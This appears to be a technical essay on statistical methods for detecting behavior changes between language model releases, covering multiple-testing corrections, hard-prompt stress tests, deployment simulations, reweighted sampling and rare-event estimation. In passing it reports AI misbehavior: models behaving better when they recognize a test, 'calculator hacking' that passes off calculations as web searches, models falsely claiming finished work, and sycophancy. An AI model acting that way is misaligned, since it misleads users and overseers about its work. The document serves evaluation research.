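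The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with twenty behaviors, each test needs a p-value of at most 0.05/20, or 0.0025. The chance of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the chances for each test, so the overall false-alarm rate is at most 5 percent even if the behaviors are related. The critical value in the sample-size formula increases from 1.96 to 3.02, so detecting a rise from 5 to 10 percent in any one behavior takes about 828 conversations per model instead of 435. With the correction but only 435 conversations per model, each test would have only about 41 percent power.

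The extra cost grows slowly, because one set of conversations serves for every behavior. Going from twenty behaviors to a hundred raises the number only to about 1,036 per model. Richter and colleagues suggest the same correction for betting tests when each behavior has its own tolerance. With twenty behaviors, the wealth for each has to reach 400 instead of 20, which takes about twice as long. (OpenAI's allowance for up to ten new failure types worked in the same way.)

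Holm's method is slightly less strict than Bonferroni. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of reported changes that are false. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.0025, the second smallest with 0.0050, the third with 0.0075, and so on, then reports every behavior up to the last one that passes. Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.012 and 0.03. Without a correction, the team would report five changes. Bonferroni and Holm would each leave one, and Benjamini–Hochberg would leave three. Benjamini–Hochberg seems suitable for deciding what to investigate next, while Bonferroni or Holm suits a decision to block a release.

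A joint test can detect that some behavior changed without identifying which one. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) describes a repeat audit of GPT-4.1 that tested whether the model treated startup founders differently according to traits such as sex, ethnicity and university. A joint test of nine such comparisons found a change since the first audit (p = 0.005), but no single comparison was significant after Holm's correction when the founders' names were the unit of analysis.

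*Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) argues that running several tests doesn't always require a correction. It accepts that the false-alarm rate rises when one decision rests on several tests, and gives the example of 14.3 percent, the rate for three independent tests at 5 percent. But if the team draws a conclusion only about sycophancy, also testing refusals doesn't change the false-alarm rate of the sycophancy test. The need for a correction therefore depends on how the team will use the results. If any one of twenty alarms would hold back the update, the decision rests on all twenty tests and needs a correction. If the team named sycophancy in advance as its main concern, it can test that at the full 5 percent and use the other tests as informal checks, much as Pocock advises for trials with several measures of a patient's response.

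### Confirming a behavior on fresh conversations

None of these corrections works for a behavior that the tester first noticed while reading the sample. For example, the new model might address the user by name in five of 20 conversations and the old model in none of its 20. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.047, but the tester would have been just as struck by five apologies or five jokes. *Why multiple hypothesis test corrections provide poor control of false positives* (2021) notes that researchers often have no clearly defined set of tests, so they don't know how many tests to correct for.

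The effect can be large even with a modest number of possible discoveries. If 100 unrelated habits each appear in one conversation in eight with both models, a particular habit has a 1.3 percent chance of showing up at least five times in 20 conversations with one model and never in 20 with the other. But the chance that at least one of the 100 does so is about 73 percent. An attentive reader will notice that habit, and a test on the same conversations will only confirm that it stood out.

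To test it properly, the tester writes down a definition of the behavior, collects new conversations with both models, and runs one test on those alone. The false-alarm rate is then 5 percent again, because the test excludes the chance results that drew attention to the habit. The new conversations should use new prompts, or the result may apply only to the original ones. The tester should not base the new sample size on the observed jump from 0 to 25 percent, which probably exaggerates the real change.

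Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) automated this procedure in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. Their system gives two models the same prompts, shows a language model about 20 pairs of replies and asks it to describe how they differ. Another language model then tries to use the description to tell the two models' replies apart on prompts not used to write it. The system applies the Benjamini–Hochberg method to the results. All replies to one prompt are used either to write descriptions or to test them, because similar replies in both groups would make the test less independent.

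One altered model had been trained to forget the Harry Potter books. On prompts about personality and values, the system proposed 135 differences from the original model, and none held up in any of three runs. On a separate set of prompts about people and other subjects, about 10 of 50 proposals held up, mostly because the altered model gave vaguer or less accurate answers. Another altered model had changed much more, having learned to imitate a reasoning model's step-by-step answers, and about 108 of 135 proposals on the personality prompts held up. A language model will evidently propose a difference whenever it is asked for one, and people comparing two sets of replies may do the same.

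The method can also find changes that nobody would have thought to test for. After ten facts in a model were edited directly, including one involving the capital of Albania, the model often described entertainers as political figures with links to Albania or the Soviet Union.

A proposal that fails on fresh prompts may still be true, because the second language model makes mistakes and a small difference may need a larger sample to detect. Pope and colleagues also warn that their system looks at typical replies and may miss rare failures. If a tester sees something dangerous once and it doesn't recur in 435 fresh conversations, its rate could still be up to about 0.7 percent by the rule of three.

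## Choosing prompts that provoke the behavior

A tester can detect a change with fewer conversations by choosing prompts that raise the behavior rate. To provoke sycophancy, the tester might call a weak poem a masterpiece and ask for an opinion, or reject the assistant's first answer. If the old model is sycophantic on 20 percent of such prompts and the new one on 40 percent, 82 conversations per model are enough to detect the difference, whereas a rise from 5 to 10 percent takes 435. Fewer are needed because the change is four times as large in percentage points, while the noise in each result is only about 70 percent greater.

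Prompts can also be too provocative. If the old model gives in 90 percent of the time and the new one 95 percent, the test again needs 435 conversations per model, because the formula gives the same result for 90 and 95 percent as for 10 and 5.

### What hard prompts leave out

The rates of 20 and 40 percent apply only to the chosen prompts, so they are not estimates of the deployment rate. Suppose that one in five ordinary conversations resembles the hard prompts, and that the old model's rate is 20 percent on those and 1.25 percent on the rest. Its deployment rate is then 5 percent. An update could change these rates in several ways:

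| Where the update raises sycophancy | Hard prompts | Other prompts | Deployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 20% to 40% | 1.25% to 2.5% | 5% to 10% |
| Only on hard prompts | 20% to 40% | stays at 1.25% | 5% to 9% |
| Only on other prompts | stays at 20% | 1.25% to 7.5% | 5% to 10% |

A test of hard prompts gives the same result in the first two rows and misses the doubling in the third. It also doesn't show how common such prompts are in ordinary use, which determines how much the deployment rate changes.

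Rates on hard prompts and in ordinary use can move in opposite directions. Williams and colleagues report that ChatGPT replies assisting violent wrongdoing fell from 35.2 per 100,000 with GPT-5 to 19.7 with GPT-5.1. On OpenAI's deliberately hard prompts for the same category, the failure rate rose from 1.8 to 4.1 percent. Detecting that rise reliably takes about 850 prompts per model, so the same rise in a smaller set could be due to chance.

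### Anthropic's stress test

Anthropic used hard prompts to test whether Claude Opus 4.7 was less sycophantic than its predecessor when giving personal guidance. It started with real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button, choosing ones in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. Using a technique called prefilling, it gave the new model part of each conversation, with the earlier replies presented as the model's own, and graded what the model wrote next. Claude tries to stay consistent within a conversation, so a sycophantic start makes a frank reply harder.

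The test is deliberately adverse and is suited to measuring whether a model can recover after a conversation has gone wrong. Opus 4.7's sycophancy rate was half that of Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance, and was also lower across the guidance topics as a whole. These figures do not show how much sycophancy fell in ordinary guidance conversations, because most of those do not begin with a sycophantic reply.

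Anthropic's training could also make the improvement larger on these prompts than elsewhere. Anthropic studied how users push back when Claude gives in, then built training scenarios about relationships from those patterns. The stress test probably contains many conversations of the same kind. Anthropic says it cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data, since many things change between models.

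Testing on prompts where the old model failed can favor the new model even if nothing has improved. Suppose both models have a sycophancy rate of 5 percent, with a correlation of 0.3 between a model's replies to the same prompt and a correlation of 0.7 between the two models' true rates across prompts. The tester collects prompts that drew a sycophantic reply from the old model, then samples fresh replies from both. The old model will be sycophantic about 34 percent of the time and the new one about 25 percent, because the tester selected prompts on which the old model tends to fail. With about 450 conversations per model, the test would usually show an improvement.

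Anthropic doesn't say whether Opus 4.6 was among the earlier models whose failures it used. If it was, part of the halving could come from this selection, though the gap in the example is smaller than that. A tester can avoid the problem by choosing prompts on which a third model failed, or by taking equal numbers of failures from each of the two models being compared.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

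OpenAI's deployment simulation uses ordinary conversations instead of prompts chosen to provoke misbehavior. Williams and colleagues sampled user messages at random from recent ChatGPT traffic, kept each conversation up to that message, and had the new model write the next reply. Automatic graders then checked the replies for each kind of misbehavior. The share of replies that fail is the forecast rate for the new model, and the same graders measure the real rate after release.

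The study used about 1.3 million conversations from the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of misbehavior, from hateful content to lying about tools. None was sycophancy as such, although one covered replies that reinforce delusional beliefs. The researchers registered forecasts before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones about six weeks later. They made these final forecasts before looking at the real rates, but not strictly before the release.

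OpenAI's existing hard prompts provided a comparison. These also come from real traffic, but OpenAI selected them because earlier models had misbehaved on them. Nine categories of disallowed content had both kinds of test, which gives 27 changes across the three updates:

| Changes in the real rate | Simulation predicted the direction | Hard prompts predicted the direction |
|---|---|---|
| By a factor of at least 1.5 | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
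| All | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |

Three of the six misses for hard prompts were about extremism. No model failed on any of the hard extremism prompts, so the test could not show a difference, even though the real rate changed by a factor of 2.5 or more at every update.

This comparison uses a small sample. Among the 13 larger changes, the simulation was right and the hard prompts were wrong in five, and the reverse never happened (exact McNemar's test, p = 0.06). Among all 27 changes, only the simulation was right in six and only the hard prompts were right in two (p = 0.29). The evidence favors ordinary conversations for predicting ordinary use, but it would be stronger with more releases.

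Models also seldom classify ordinary conversations as tests, which matters because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would with users. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label conversations as real use or tests, it labeled about 5 percent of both the real and the simulated ones as tests, compared with nearly all of those from several conventional test suites.

### Where the simulation failed

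The size of a rate was harder to predict than its direction. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 15 or 6.7. For GPT-5.4, simply assuming that every rate would stay where it had been with GPT-5.2 worked about as well. The simulation was closer than that assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66).

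It was closer than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. OpenAI reasonably considers the large changes the most important to get right, but nobody knows before a release which categories will have them. A forecast of no change is also bound to do badly on rates selected because they changed.

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model passes off calculations as web searches. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the simulation predicted a large fall, but the rate more than tripled.

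Sampling more conversations would not have fixed this. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write new replies to its own users' conversations. If the simulation had reproduced ChatGPT exactly, the rates would have matched those in real use, apart from chance. They differed widely for the behaviors with the largest errors, which suggests that the testing setup was responsible. One likely reason is that the simulation didn't run the model through the same software that serves users, a mismatch OpenAI says it has since corrected. Tools such as web search are also hard to reproduce because their results change from day to day.

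Changes in what users asked mattered less. With a perfect testing setup, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. These changes may matter more after an update that gives the model new abilities, since users will then start conversations that the old traffic does not contain.

### The same test with public conversations

Testers outside OpenAI cannot sample its users' conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll repeated the simulation with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat. WildChat is a public collection of chats that people agreed to share in return for free access to older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024.

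Forecasts based on WildChat were weaker than those based on recent ChatGPT conversations, but still useful. Williams and colleagues put the average error at a factor of 2.44 for WildChat, compared with 1.75 for the ChatGPT conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance, so a tester should not base a release decision on one such comparison.

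Old conversations are least informative about new uses. Six of the 19 categories in Sheahan and Carroll's study involve behavior common in longer tasks with tools, such as a model claiming to have finished work it has not done. The errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the other 13. About two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3 percent consist only of a greeting. WildChat may be more suitable for sycophancy in ordinary chat, but it has so few long exchanges that it would probably underrepresent users who keep pushing back.

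### Oversampling and reweighting

A tester can include extra hard prompts and correct for them afterward. In stratified sampling, the tester divides ordinary conversations into groups (strata), samples each group separately, and weights each group's rate by its share of ordinary use.

In the earlier example, hard prompts are 20 percent of ordinary conversations. Suppose the tester samples 125 conversations from that group and 125 from the rest, and the old model is sycophantic in 25 of the first and 2 of the second. The raw rate is 27 out of 250, or 10.8 percent, but the weighted estimate is

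0.2 × 25/125 + 0.8 × 2/125 = 5.3 percent

which is close to the true 5 percent. The standard error is about 1.1 points, compared with 1.4 for 250 conversations sampled at random. The savings in a comparison between models are larger:

| Prompts | Conversations per model | Estimates the deployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mix | 435 | yes |
| Half hard and half other, reweighted | about 250 | yes |
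| Hard only | 82 | no |

These figures assume that the rates double in both groups. The middle design seems the best of the three for a team that wants to know what users will experience. It also shows which group changed, so it would detect the update that affects only the other prompts. But the tester needs to know how common each group is in ordinary use. If hard prompts made up 10 percent of conversations instead of the assumed 20 percent, the old model's true rate would be 3.1 percent, but the estimate would still be near 5 percent.

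Taking too many conversations from the hard group makes the estimate worse. If the tester took 240 conversations from the hard group and only 10 from the rest, the standard error would rise to 2.9 points, twice that of a plain random sample. Each of the ten would represent 8 percent of all conversations, so one sycophantic reply among them would raise the estimate by 8 points.

Importance sampling extends the method from groups to individual prompts. If a prompt has probability p(x) in ordinary use and the tester draws it with probability q(x), each failure on it counts as p(x)/q(x) of a failure:

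estimate = (1/n) · Σ yᵢ · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here yᵢ is 1 if conversation i shows the behavior and 0 otherwise. In the example, the tester draws hard prompts 2.5 times as often as they occur, so each failure on a hard prompt counts as 0.4 and each failure on any other prompt counts as 1.6. The estimate is again 5.3 percent.

Dobi and colleagues use this method at Pinterest to estimate what share of views goes to content that violates a policy. Existing safety models give each item a risk score, and the chance of selecting an item is proportional to its views times its score. The score does not affect the label, and a small constant gives even items with very low scores some chance of selection. With the same labeling budget, samples chosen this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples chosen by views alone. A tester could do something similar with a classifier that takes little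 compute and scores prompts by how likely they are to draw a sycophantic reply.

Dobi and colleagues tested how strongly to favor risky items in a simulation with 10,000 labels and a violation rate of 0.5 percent. Using the risk scores to choose items narrowed the confidence interval by 46 percent, which would otherwise take about 3.4 times as many labels. Squaring the scores narrowed it by about another 15 percent. Raising them to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain scores, because a few low-risk items then carried very large weights. Making the risk scores less accurate widened the interval by up to 63 percent, but the estimates stayed correct on average, so a poor classifier only means that more labels are needed for the same precision.

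### Estimating rates too low to observe

Williams and colleagues suggest a similar approach for failures as rare as one in 10 million conversations. Reweighting alone does not help if the tester has no idea which prompts cause the failure. Researchers have therefore developed ways to search for those prompts, make failures more likely, or extrapolate from near misses.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested estimation methods on very small models, where they could check the estimates. They chose outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and measured the true probabilities by running the models on about 4.3 billion random inputs. They limited each method to about 65,000 model runs, too few to see most of these outputs even once.

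The importance sampling methods use the model's internal calculations to find inputs that make the rare output more likely, sample more of those inputs, and reweight the results. The other approach, activation extrapolation, needs no example of the rare output. It records the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output, on ordinary inputs, then fits a probability distribution to them and calculates how often that distribution would produce the rare output. One version splits each set of activations into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 real samples into about 4 billion artificial ones, but it assumes that the two parts vary independently.

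Importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation, and both outperformed plain random sampling. But a search that finds no triggering input gives an estimate of zero, however common such inputs are. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) found that this often happens for the rarest outputs. It also found that activation extrapolation tends to overestimate rare events, because uncorrelated parts of an activation can still depend on each other. Wu and Hilton's experiments covered only single-token outputs at temperature 0, on inputs whose tokens were chosen independently. Sycophancy depends on the meaning of whole conversations, so these methods would need considerable changes to measure it.

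Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, keep the prompt fixed and change the model instead. They add a vector to the model's internal activations that makes it more likely to misbehave, sample replies from this altered model, and weight each reply by how much less likely the original model was to write it. Suppose 100 of 500 replies from the altered model are sycophantic, and each was 1,000 times as likely to come from the altered model as from the original. Each then counts as a thousandth of a sycophantic reply, so the estimated rate for the original model is 0.1/500, or 1 in 5,000. At that rate, a sample of 500 replies from the original model would have about a 90 percent chance of containing no sycophantic replies.

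Angell and colleagues tested this on harmful requests and on 20 leading questions that could draw sycophantic replies. The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary replies per prompt but took 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For sycophancy, the method was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greatest when failures were rarest. It requires a reliable grader and access to the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for most commercial assistants. The altered model must also fail in the same ways as the original. If the altered model rarely produces one of the original's kinds of sycophancy, the sample may contain no examples of that kind, and the estimate will be too low.

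The lowest estimates are hard to verify because 10,000 ordinary replies are too few to confirm a rate far below 1 in 10,000. The comparison on harmful requests also excluded prompts that produced no failures in those replies. A rate for one prompt may not apply to a slightly different one. Paraphrasing one harmful request raised the estimated probability of a harmful reply from 5 in a trillion to about 1 in 670.

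Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this variation between prompts to forecast what will happen in a larger deployment. They estimate each test prompt's own probability of causing a failure, then look at how the highest probabilities grow with the number of prompts. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that under certain conditions

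−ln(−ln p_max) ≈ c + d · ln n

where p_max is the highest probability expected among n prompts, and c and d come from a line fitted to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the highest failure probability is 1 percent and the tenth-highest is 0.1 percent. The tenth-highest is about the highest to expect among 100 prompts. A line through these two points gives a highest probability of 4.6 percent among 10,000 prompts and 13 percent among 100,000. The tester may not have seen a single failure, but can forecast that 100,000 user prompts will probably include one that fails about one time in eight.

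When 900 prompts were used to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts for dangerous requests were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the sample sizes tested, 72 percent were that close, and about a third were too low. Fitting a bell curve to the scores of all the prompts gave worse forecasts, 72 percent of which were too low, because typical prompts are a poor guide to extreme ones.

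A forecast based on ten prompts can change considerably if the tester draws a different ten. It also assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. That assumption fails if people adapt their requests to get around the model's refusals. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for deployments up to about a thousand times the size of the test, but a popular assistant receives far more requests than that.

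Extrapolation is least reliable when the worst prompts differ in kind from those in the test. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 contains a phrase that always makes the model fail. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 2 percent chance of including the phrase, and if it doesn't, the ten highest probabilities give no sign of the problem. In a service with a million conversations a day, about 20 would include the phrase.
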